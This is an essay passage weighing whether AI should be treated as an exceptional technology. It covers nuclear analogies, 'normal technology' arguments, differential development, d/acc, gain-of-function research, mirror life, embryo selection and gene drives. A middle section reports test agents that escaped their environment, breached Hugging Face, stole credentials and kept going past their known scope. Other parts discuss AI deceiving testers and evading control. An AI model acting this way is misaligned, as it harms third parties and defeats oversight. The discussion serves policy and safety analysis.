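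Whether humanity is in that position depends on the odds. Suppose war and other disasters have a 10% chance of destroying civilisation this century, and a safe superintelligence would halve that. Building superintelligence would then improve the odds of survival if the chance of it killing everyone were below about 5%. That condition is met at Aaronson's 2% but not at Alexander's 50%. People could also build it later, and if a few decades of research could cut the risk from 5% to 1%, waiting could be better than either building now or never building. Those who decide against building it now can often change their minds, which would be impossible after extinction.

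The betting argument therefore explains why someone might accept many disasters like Chernobyl and still refuse one superintelligence. It is a good answer to people who think that loving technology means accepting every technology, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone.

### Are they making the anti-nuclear movement's mistake?

Opponents of nuclear power were also certain that the technology they feared was special. Aaronson says he constantly thinks about the activists of the 1970s and 1980s, who believed they were saving the world from bombs and meltdowns. In his view, they drove up the cost of nuclear power, made the world more dependent on fossil fuels, and so helped cause the climate crisis.

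Many AI-concerned people find this comparison uncomfortable because they agree with him about nuclear power. Alexander replies that people are allowed to take the "inside view", which means judging a case by its own details rather than by how similar cases turned out. If Osama bin Laden were opening a laboratory to make a supervirus, he could say that people who shut down laboratories out of exaggerated fear have usually done more harm than good. The right response would be to point to who he is and what the laboratory is for.

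The bin Laden example works because everyone already agrees about him. Alexander acknowledges that opponents of every technology may have some story about why theirs is a special case, and he offered the betting argument partly to avoid this problem. Commenters thought the argument ran into the same problem. Many anti-nuclear campaigners also believed they were preventing the end of the world, so by their own estimates they too were refusing to bet everything.

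Anti-nuclear campaigners could check their fears against a safety record, while people worried about advanced AI cannot. By the 1980s, reactors had been running for decades, and anyone could compare the deaths they caused with the deaths caused by coal. A campaigner who ignored that record was making an avoidable mistake. There is no such record for superintelligence, because none has been built. AI-concerned people therefore can't be refuted in the same way, but they also can't point to past disasters and have to rely on arguments about how such a system would behave.

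The nuclear record also complicates the case for less caution. One of Alexander's commenters noted that reactors may be safe today partly because governments regulated them heavily and companies built them slowly. A reader told Aaronson that activists in the 1970s expected oil to run out soon, so they couldn't easily have foreseen that blocking reactors would mean decades more of fossil fuels.

A fair way to tell a real exception from special pleading is to name the feature that sets the technology apart and apply the same rule to any other technology that has it. For AI, the feature is that a system might model its inspectors and try to pass their tests, which a reactor doesn't do. Applying the rule consistently answers the charge that people worried about AI have simply picked a technology they dislike, but it doesn't establish whether AI systems will have that feature to a dangerous degree.

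### Is "technology" the right comparison?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI's US branch thinks technologies vary far too much for their overall record to predict how AI will turn out. When people say that everyone always thinks "this time is different", they are using all technology as a reference class, the set of past cases from which they predict the next. That set includes ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors for people with diabetes, and computer viruses, so the fact that most technologies turned out well is little evidence about any one of them.

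Elmore thinks people who hear criticism of AI as criticism of technology are making a "bucket error". She borrows an example from the rationalist writer Anna Salamon, in which a little girl is told that she has misspelled a word. The girl bursts into tears and denies it, because in her mind being a writer and spelling correctly are the same thing. AI is a technology, but Elmore says one could just as accurately call it a weapon or, once it becomes general enough, an alien mind. Those categories lead to quite different predictions. She also notices that people who boast about technology's record tend to leave out chemical and nuclear weapons, and she doubts that restrictions on those weapons have held the world back.

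People who responded to Elmore defended a weaker rule, that we should presume new technology is good until the evidence against it is strong enough. One compared this to the rule that lying is wrong. Most people accept that some lies are justified, but they demand a good reason for each because liars are skilled at finding excuses. This commenter also thinks many people are biased against whatever is new while happily using what was new ten years ago, and that the presumption helps correct for this bias.

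This seems right but incomplete, and Elmore's opponents and allies may disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky and Soares also start from a presumption in favour of technology and believe they have the evidence to override it, so the disagreement is about how much evidence that should take.

A bolder reply is that the class of all technology is the only honest choice. Nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so putting it in a class with weapons assumes the answer, while the broader class at least contains thousands of examples. But more examples help only if they bear on the question. Suppose 1,000 major inventions have appeared and none has killed everyone. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, puts the risk from the next one at 1 in 1,002. That estimate would be a poor guide if the first 1,000 were ploughs and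 hair clips, which couldn't have killed everyone whatever people did with them. We also could only ever observe a record without extinction, because nobody would be alive to count the inventions if one of them had killed everyone.

Someone can find technology's good record persuasive and still change their mind about AI. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) explains why he went from being generally optimistic about AI to being extremely concerned. On economics, he had thought automation was good because people had automated 99% of the jobs that existed in 1790 without causing mass unemployment. His views on alignment and control also changed.

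### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most thorough case against treating AI as an exception. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

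They expect slow effects because, after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products and people have to reorganise their work around them. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

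Narayanan and Kapoor think the same process will catch a dangerous AI, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners will switch it off long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

This would fail if an AI behaved well only to win trust. They discuss that possibility, and agree that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. But they regard deception as an engineering problem, and think developers have the advantages of being able to look inside a model and use other AI systems to detect it. They would also rely more on defences around the model than on giving it good values. Operators can limit its access, monitor what it does, and build in automatic shutdowns.

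They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't support ignoring the risk in the meantime. If astronomers had been unable to take more measurements before 2032, a 2% chance would have been a good reason to prepare.

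Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probabilities that people on all sides quote. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. For AI catastrophe, they say, there is neither a useful reference class nor a precise model, so the estimates are guesses that often differ by orders of magnitude. If they are right, Alexander's 50% and Aaronson's 2% are both unreliable, but the record of past technology can't show that the risk is low either. They do use that record to predict how fast AI will spread, assuming that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This assumption seems reasonable for predicting how quickly hospitals will buy software, but it is a weaker basis for predicting whether a new kind of system will deceive its developers.

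The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that, within two to ten years, AI systems will start improving themselves in a loop that ends with abilities far beyond anything Narayanan and Kapoor consider. Slow adoption by customers would not prevent this, because the improvement would happen inside the companies that build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a loop is possible but think AI research is more likely to be automated gradually. Much of the dispute is about this forecast. A review in Prospect, *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), takes a position between the two, treating AI as neither magical nor normal and as far harder to understand than electricity or the internet.

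The forecast matters for policy because the remedies conflict. Allowing only a few closely watched companies to build powerful AI gives governments a better chance of containing a superintelligence, but it also gives those companies more power and means that a flaw in one model can affect everyone who uses it. Letting many people use and modify powerful models spreads power more widely and leaves defenders better equipped. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if they are wrong about superintelligence, this approach would make it harder to control.

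### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence about both forecasts. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had been inside part of its internal systems, but it didn't know who was running the agent. Five days later, as ElcomSoft recounts, OpenAI said that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability and had switched off their usual refusals to help with cyberattacks.

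The agents had escaped the test environment. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a campaign of about four and a half days, from which investigators recovered some 17,600 actions. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the attacker stole cloud and other sensitive credentials, but Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

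Some of the agents' reasoning is alarming. The newsletter Against Moloch describes "a kind of reckless herd mentality" and quotes an agent that recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

These agents pursued an objective in ways their developers hadn't authorised, and at least one continued after noting that it was out of bounds. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only does what its users ask. It also exposes a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect harm to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and they rely on early tests to catch bad behaviour, but in this case the harm to an outside company came from a test.

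The attack doesn't show that the agents had a lasting wish for power or had been waiting for a chance to act. OpenAI had asked them to hack and had removed a safeguard against it. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames the way people managed the system, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that better limits on the agents' access might have stopped them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposes a huge blind spot in policy.

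The defence gave some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the attack, and the company used AI again to reconstruct what had happened. It had to use a Chinese model because safeguards in leading American models, meant to stop attackers, also blocked its work on malicious software. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over this led more than 40 organisations to form an alliance to develop open security tools.

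Hugging Face also got a second try. It could investigate, replace the stolen credentials and strengthen its defences, as an airline might after a crash. People who expect AI to become dangerous gradually can reasonably count this among the survivable failures that developers learn from. People who want a halt can answer that these agents left investigators thousands of recorded actions to study, and that a more capable AI might leave fewer.

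## Which other technologies do they want slowed, and by what rule?

Some people who worry about AI also want to hold back other technologies. Bostrom would discourage amateur genetic engineering and let only a few monitored companies make DNA to order. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has tested whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. He has also argued that researchers should stop trying to identify viruses that could start one, and he joined 37 other scientists in warning against building a kind of bacterium that doesn't exist yet.

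A list like that could just be a list of things that frighten them. It would be more convincing if one rule covered these technologies but not the reactors, vaccines and driverless cars that many of the same people want.

### Putting protection first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom doubted that anyone could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could affect how fast each technology arrives, and therefore the order in which they arrive. His rule, differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He regarded a development that helps attack and defence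 equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it.

Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would reduce other risks. For example, superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period between the first self-replicating nanomachines and a defence against them. He also wanted faster progress in surveillance and in making people cleverer.

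In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. He wonders whether people's verdicts simply follow whatever frightens them at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily, and compares them to the locks on his house, which he thinks are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar.

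*Differential technology development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three colleagues, restates the rule for governments and funders. It advises them to look for technologies that reduce the risks of others, and to change the timing so that the protective ones come first. A protective technology can be a safety technology, which modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal plant; a defensive technology, which limits the harm without changing the risky one; or a substitute, such as solar power in place of coal.

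The rule works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can also change when it arrives. Sandbrink and his colleagues think both are sometimes possible. They first called the idea a "principle", but in the retitled paper they call it a "consideration", which seems about right because the rule works only sometimes.

Solar power is good evidence that people can speed up a protective technology. According to Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of total shipments. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90%.

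Attempts to slow technologies down have had mixed results. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it. In the 1990s the United States failed to keep advanced encryption from spreading, because people could easily send computer code across borders. But governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and bans on human cloning have held because hardly anyone wants to do it.

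Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decision. Frontier AI meets only the first condition, since it needs huge data centres but a great many people want it and several governments would have to agree to a ban.

### What if there is a black ball?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than good policy.

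He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have closed physics departments, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret. After a few cities had been destroyed, police might have confiscated every pane of glass. Real nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that until physicists investigated.

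The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law.
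- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. A disaster on that scale needn't be an existential catastrophe, so someone can accept the hypothesis without expecting extinction.

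Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. Background checks and control over DNA synthesis would protect against some black balls. But a general defence against easy mass destruction would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, which could itself become a catastrophe under a bad government. The hypothesis gives a reason to want a rule for slowing technologies, but no method for recognising a black ball before someone draws it.

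### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin wanted protection without a world police force. Fortune (2023) described his 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism* (2023), as a response to the manifesto Andreessen had published the month before. Buterin thanks Nate Soares for feedback on the essay, although Soares wants a halt to AI and Buterin was writing partly to offer an alternative.

Vitalik Buterin's "My techno-optimism" begins with the enormous benefits of technology and the great harm that even a decade's delay can do. Buterin makes an exception for AI because he considers it a new type of mind that might overtake humans, but he distrusts plans that would give a small group extreme power over it. His programme, d/acc, would speed up technologies that favour defence, especially ones that people can use without relying on a central authority. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and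 differential.

He thinks places that are hard to attack tend to have better governments. Switzerland's mountains protected it from its neighbours, so it could remain open and democratic, while people on the Mongolian steppes had to conquer or be conquered. These examples are selective, since Japan is also hard to invade and was a militarist empire in the 1930s. Still, a country that feels safe has less reason to accept a strongman, and the case for clean air and vaccines doesn't depend on his theory of history.

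In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a 2024 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin describes four kinds of defence.

| Threat | What he would speed up | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Large physical attacks | Local solar power and food production, satellite internet | He thinks most deaths in a big nuclear war would come from broken supply chains |
| Disease | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, sewage monitoring, faster vaccines | They make every pandemic less dangerous, natural or not |
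| Clearly hostile information, such as fraud | Tools that protect people from scams and hacking | Everyone except the attacker gains |
| Disputed information | Systems such as Community Notes on X, in which users add context to posts | No official has to decide what is true |

His strongest example is disease. He imagines someone releasing a highly contagious virus that kills 45% of the people it infects. Today it would probably reach every major city before anyone understood what was happening. With routine sewage monitoring, some country might notice it weeks earlier, and with clean indoor air it would spread more slowly. He thinks many such measures require no coercion and at most $5 billion of government money. Yet governments lost interest in them once Covid left the news.

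He is warier about weapons. Someone might build a defensive drone because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that an army is using it in a war the builder opposes.

Buterin admits that the rule helps less with superintelligence. Some opponents of central control hope that many competing AIs will keep one another in check, but he fears that the strongest would gain a permanent lead. He prefers tools that keep humans involved in each decision, and eventually brain-computer interfaces.

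A year later, Buterin (2025) reported in *d/acc* that open-source vaccines had progressed and interest in indoor air quality was growing. He also proposed making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. His other AI proposal, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), was a "soft pause", built into industrial hardware, that could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99%.

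Although Buterin fears central control, he proposes a global off switch for AI chips. He argues that the switch would be temporary and would apply to all the chips or none, so no government could shut down its rivals' chips and keep its own running. That would make the switch harder to abuse, though some international body would still have to decide when to use it.

### Who pays for defence, and who decides what it is?

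In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) calls Buterin's essay "a terrific vision" but doubts that it is enough. Safety is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. A company that stops a pandemic before it starts would probably earn even less, because nobody would know what it had prevented. Buterin urges developers to build profitable defensive products, but he doesn't explain how to make defence more profitable than attack.

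Nielsen also thinks d/acc gives too little attention to people who have technology imposed on them. Anyone may modify an open-source web browser, but very few people know how, so the toolmakers still have control.

Nielsen's biggest worry is "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. He finds Buterin's d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, there may be no defence against some of them, and the only protection would be not to discover them, which d/acc has no way to ensure.

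Even when money is available, funders need to know which technologies are defensive. Nielsen has heard well-informed people insist that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help humans keep up with AI, and others insist they are obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to influence minds. During the Cold War, many analysts feared that an American missile shield, though it sounds defensive, would make an American first strike more likely, because the Soviet Union wouldn't be able to retaliate effectively.

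Virus hunting caused the same dispute between people who all wanted to prevent pandemics. In 2021 the American aid agency USAID started a $125 million programme to find unknown animal viruses that might infect people. Supporters saw it as an early-warning system. Esvelt and other critics feared that a public list of the most dangerous viruses would be more useful to an attacker than to vaccine makers. USAID closed the programme in 2023.

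Experts can badly misjudge how research will be used, even when they have every reason to get it right. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no objection to publishing his work, which American engineers then used to design stealth aircraft. But Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. For example, people can see how a project to make a virus spread more easily could go wrong, even if they don't know its details.

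By the same reasoning, he expects the rule to work less well for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects, and frontier AI is one of these. Supporters can partly avoid the problem by applying the rule within AI research, so that methods for checking and controlling AI advance faster than its abilities. That is a much clearer instruction than "speed up good AI", although some research will advance both the methods and the abilities.

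Even if everyone agreed on what was safe in principle, people would still make mistakes. If 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic favours protective work, because if 20 funders each have a 5% chance of backing a neglected vaccine, the chance that at least one does is also about 64%. A society can therefore leave protective research to many separate funders, but it needs some common authority over the most dangerous experiments.

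Buterin worries that an institution strong enough to stop a profitable AI product everywhere would attract people who want to stop other things, including the genetic engineering he hopes will make people cleverer.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but people disagree about work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say this work shows which natural viruses to watch and helps people prepare vaccines. Opponents say that an accident, or someone misusing the published results, could start a pandemic.

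In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such research on flu in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. If the pandemic killed between 20 million and 1.4 billion people, that would average 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of research in one laboratory. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did some of the research, replied that laboratory safeguards made the risk far smaller. These estimates are too far apart to settle the matter, but researchers should have to show that a project has a large benefit if it has even a small chance of killing millions.

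The United States has changed its rules several times:

- **2014.** The government paused funding for certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories.
- **2017.** It lifted the pause and set up a special review for the riskiest proposals. The review covered only a handful of projects.
- **May 2024.** The White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later.
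- **May 2025.** The day before that date, President Trump ordered a replacement. He ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until the new policy was ready.

The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the September 2025 deadline and still had not issued one when 2026 began. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis that many researchers considered ordinary. A quick pause on AI could run into the same problem, because officials can halt work in a few days but may take much longer to agree on which work the pause should cover.

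### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies.

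Kate Adamala and the group she helped lead thought that building a mirror cell was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. They didn't object to research on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting medicines. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

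In February 2025, many participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California endorsed the recommendation against creating mirror life. Scientists then met in Paris in June and in Manchester in September to discuss which work should be off limits. They agreed much more about the finished organism than about the earlier steps. Some researchers who work on mirror molecules fear that a cautious rule would stop useful chemistry long before anyone came close to making a living mirror cell.

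Mirror life is an almost ideal case for Bostrom's rule. Making it would take scarce skills and a lot of money, there is no large market for it, and few people would lose much if nobody ever built it. With superintelligence, trillions of dollars are at stake, so the restraint shown by a few biologists doesn't tell us much about how AI companies would respond to a warning.

### Five tests

Much of the disagreement about attack and defence disappears if we ask about specific features of a technology. The reasons people give for treating AI differently suggest five tests: how many people a failure could harm, whether those people agreed to the risk, whether anyone could reverse the damage, how soon people would notice a mistake, and whether defences can keep up.

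| Technology | People at risk | Consent | Reversible? | Feedback | Does defence keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A region | Partial | Partly | Fast for accidents, slow for cancers | Mostly |
| A new drug | Mainly its users | Usually | Withdrawal is easy, some injuries are permanent | Weeks to years | Mostly |
| Gain-of-function research on possible pandemic viruses | Potentially millions | No | No, once it spreads | Often late | Too slowly |
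| Mirror life | Potentially most people, and other species | No | Probably not | Perhaps only after release | Probably not |
| Superintelligence | Potentially everyone | No | Not after a takeover | Possibly misleading | Unknown |

A drug mostly endangers people who choose to take it, although thalidomide injured children who had no choice. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, but most estimates of its eventual death toll range from hundreds to tens of thousands. Covid, whatever its origin, killed well over 10 million people, so a laboratory accident with a similar virus could kill as many. Mirror life and superintelligence could kill the most people, so the argument from scope applies most strongly to them.

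Patients can refuse a drug, and people who live near a proposed reactor can at least vote or object, but nobody outside a virus laboratory is asked to consent to its risks. Reversibility separates these technologies in a similar way. A government can withdraw a drug or close a reactor, but it can't recall a virus that has reached 50 countries. Even after a reactor closes, the land around a bad accident may stay contaminated for decades.

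Doctors took about four years to connect thalidomide with birth defects, which was slow but soon enough to save most of the world's children. A laboratory leak may go unnoticed for weeks, and experts still dispute how Covid began. A superintelligence could mislead its testers by behaving well during tests. Engineers can build containment domes around reactors, and regulators can watch for drugs' side effects. But even the extraordinarily fast Covid vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, and the scientists who warned about mirror life thought medicines would probably protect, at most, some of the people exposed.

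Nuclear power and new drugs pass the tests and the other three technologies fail, so people concerned about AI can give a consistent reason for their list. The tests don't show that the list is right. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will remain a controllable tool would fill in the last row more like the row for nuclear power. An opponent of nuclear power could also say that reactors help countries build bombs, which would put far more than a region at risk.

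The table also leaves out benefits. A technology that fails all five tests might still be worth having if the gain is large and it is very unlikely to go wrong. People who already know what answer they want can also easily choose tests that give it. Human enhancement and gene drives are harder cases for the rule, because people concerned about AI often favour these technologies, while others want to restrain them.

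### Making people cleverer

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that cleverer humans could make AI safe, and some people who share this hope want to use genetic technology to produce them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, started the Berkeley Genomics Project to promote this technology. Buterin also supports the general aim.

The method available today is embryo selection. A couple undergoing IVF produce several embryos, a company estimates each one's likely traits from its DNA, and the couple choose which to implant. The expected gain is the standard deviation of the predicted scores multiplied by a number that depends on how many embryos there are, about 1.54 for ten. Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated in 2014 that if a test could capture all the inherited differences between siblings, the standard deviation would be around 7.5 IQ points and the gain from ten embryos about 11.5.

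Real tests capture only a small part of those differences. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the best-scoring embryo would be about 2.5 IQ points above the average. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the company Heliospect was offering customers a gain of more than six points for up to $50,000. Either gain would be too small to produce a generation of geniuses, so people who hope to solve alignment this way mostly look to future methods, such as editing many genes in one embryo.

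The plan is also slow, because a child born in 2030 is unlikely to do important research before 2050. It therefore makes sense only alongside a long halt to AI development, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares present it. It offers no help to someone who expects superintelligence within ten years and thinks a halt is impossible.

Cleverer people wouldn't necessarily use their abilities to make AI safe. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, warns that intelligence augmentation might help against a rogue AI but could also create new opportunities for misuse. Some enhanced children might grow up to build dangerous AI. Supporters can reply that AI already attracts very clever people, and that understanding why a system is dangerous may take more ability than building it. That is possible, but nobody has shown it, and helping both safety work and dangerous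 AI development isn't enough to satisfy Bostrom's rule.

Bioethicists have more immediate objections. Genes affect several traits at once, so choosing embryos for educational success could raise the risk of bipolar disorder, as Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in 2021. The predictions also work less well for people whose ancestors weren't European, because most of the data comes from Europeans. If only the rich can afford reliable embryo selection, their children could gain a biological advantage on top of the advantages they already have. Supporters answer that governments could subsidise it, as some do IVF, but that would mean the government judging which children are better to have.

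No child consents to their genes, with or without embryo selection, and without selection a different child would usually have been born. So it's hard to say that selection wrongs the child, unless the procedure itself does damage. Editing is different, because a mistake could injure a particular person and pass to their descendants. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a court sent him to prison for three years. In May 2025 three professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on using edited embryos to start pregnancies.

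Many disability advocates object to embryo selection even if it is safe. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, argued that parents who reject an embryo because of a disability judge the whole person by one trait. On this view, selection implies to people who have the disability that it would have been better if someone else had been born instead. Advocates also point out that many of the disadvantages of disability come from inaccessible buildings and hostile employers, which society could change. They fear that society will have less reason to change them as fewer people have disabilities.

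A common reply is that people can try to prevent a condition without looking down on anyone who has it. Doctors advise women to take folic acid to prevent spina bifida, and few people find this insulting. The comparison isn't exact, because folic acid makes a child healthier, whereas selection chooses a different child. There is some evidence against the fear of losing support. In many rich countries, people with Down's syndrome live much longer and have better schooling than they did before prenatal screening became common. Support might still decline for rarer conditions, which have fewer families to campaign.

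The history of eugenics makes these arguments harder to dismiss. The philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks parents have good reason to choose the child likely to have the best life. Supporters of selection stress that parents would decide for themselves, whereas twentieth-century governments sterilised people by force. That is a major moral difference. But parents may feel pressure to select if everyone else does, and a project to breed people who can save the world assigns those children a role before they are born.

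Enhancement is closer to a new drug than to superintelligence on the five tests. Each mistake would harm few people, at least at first, though those people couldn't consent and the results would take decades to appear. The rule therefore allows careful trials, but it doesn't address Asch's objection, which isn't about catastrophe.

### Gene drives against malaria

A gene normally has about an even chance of passing to each offspring. A gene drive raises that chance, so that a genetic change can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria, a disease that kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, gave $17.5 million to Target Malaria, a research group working on this, although many environmentalists want to stop the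 technology.

A gene drive looks worse than nuclear power by these tests. It could spread into countries whose people had not consented to it, and it would be hard to recall. People might not notice ecological harm for years. In 2016 more than 160 organisations called for a moratorium. Two years later, the parties to the UN's biodiversity treaty agreed to allow releases only after case-by-case risk assessment, and said that developers should seek the consent of affected communities where appropriate.

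Supporters reply that the worst plausible outcome is far smaller than a pandemic. Only a few of the more than 3,000 mosquito species carry most of Africa's malaria, and researchers haven't found a predator that depends on those few. They also argue that if a method would halve malaria deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 300,000 more deaths. They make the same argument for faster drug approval, and it has the same weakness here, because nobody yet knows whether the method would work that well in the wild.

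They don't treat the tests of consent and reversibility as absolute requirements. They will accept an irreversible change to a mosquito population if the likely benefit is large and the damage limited, but are much stricter when a failure could kill a large part of humanity.

Esvelt was one of the first to propose building gene drives with modern gene-editing tools, but he is more cautious about them than many supporters. He later regretted suggesting that conservationists could use drives that spread indefinitely, though he thinks malaria may be serious enough to justify one. He has worked on versions designed to die out after a limited number of generations, and he wants researchers to publish their plans before starting experiments so that people who would be affected can object.

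Consent may be the hardest part in practice. Target Malaria spent years explaining its work to villagers in Burkina Faso, where it released modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive as an early step. In August 2025, days after another release, the country's military government ordered the project to stop.

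## If delay costs lives in medicine, does delaying AI cost lives too?

People who complain about the victims of slow drug approval can't ignore the possible victims of a pause in AI. If advanced AI would have cured a disease in 2035, and a pause delays the cure until 2040, the people who die of it in between also belong in Alex Tabarrok's "invisible graveyard". Marc Andreessen makes this argument in his manifesto, but he rejects the idea of existential risk. The argument is harder to dismiss when Nick Bostrom makes it, because he has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive may do best to accept even a high risk that superintelligence kills them.

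### What a year's delay has to buy

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose a successful superintelligence would save all of them and a failed one would kill everybody. About 0.75% of the world's population would then die during a one-year delay, so for people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A cut from 10% to 9% would be enough, but a cut from 10% to 9.5% would not.

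The exact threshold is lower, because an AI that fails saves nobody. If *d* is the share of people who die in a year, *p*₀ the risk now and *p*₁ the risk after the delay, waiting saves more lives when

*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *d*(1 − *p*₁).

If the risk would still be 50% after the one-year delay, the delay has to reduce it by only about 0.38 percentage points. The table below omits this correction and changes one assumption at a time.

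| Assumption | Risk that a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| AI would save everyone who dies | 0.75 points |
| AI would save half of them | 0.38 points |
| A year's pause delays the cures by only three months | 0.19 points |
| AI cures diseases but doesn't stop ageing | About 0.19 points |
| The next 10 billion people to be born count equally | 0.34 points |
| Everyone who could ever live counts equally | Practically nothing |

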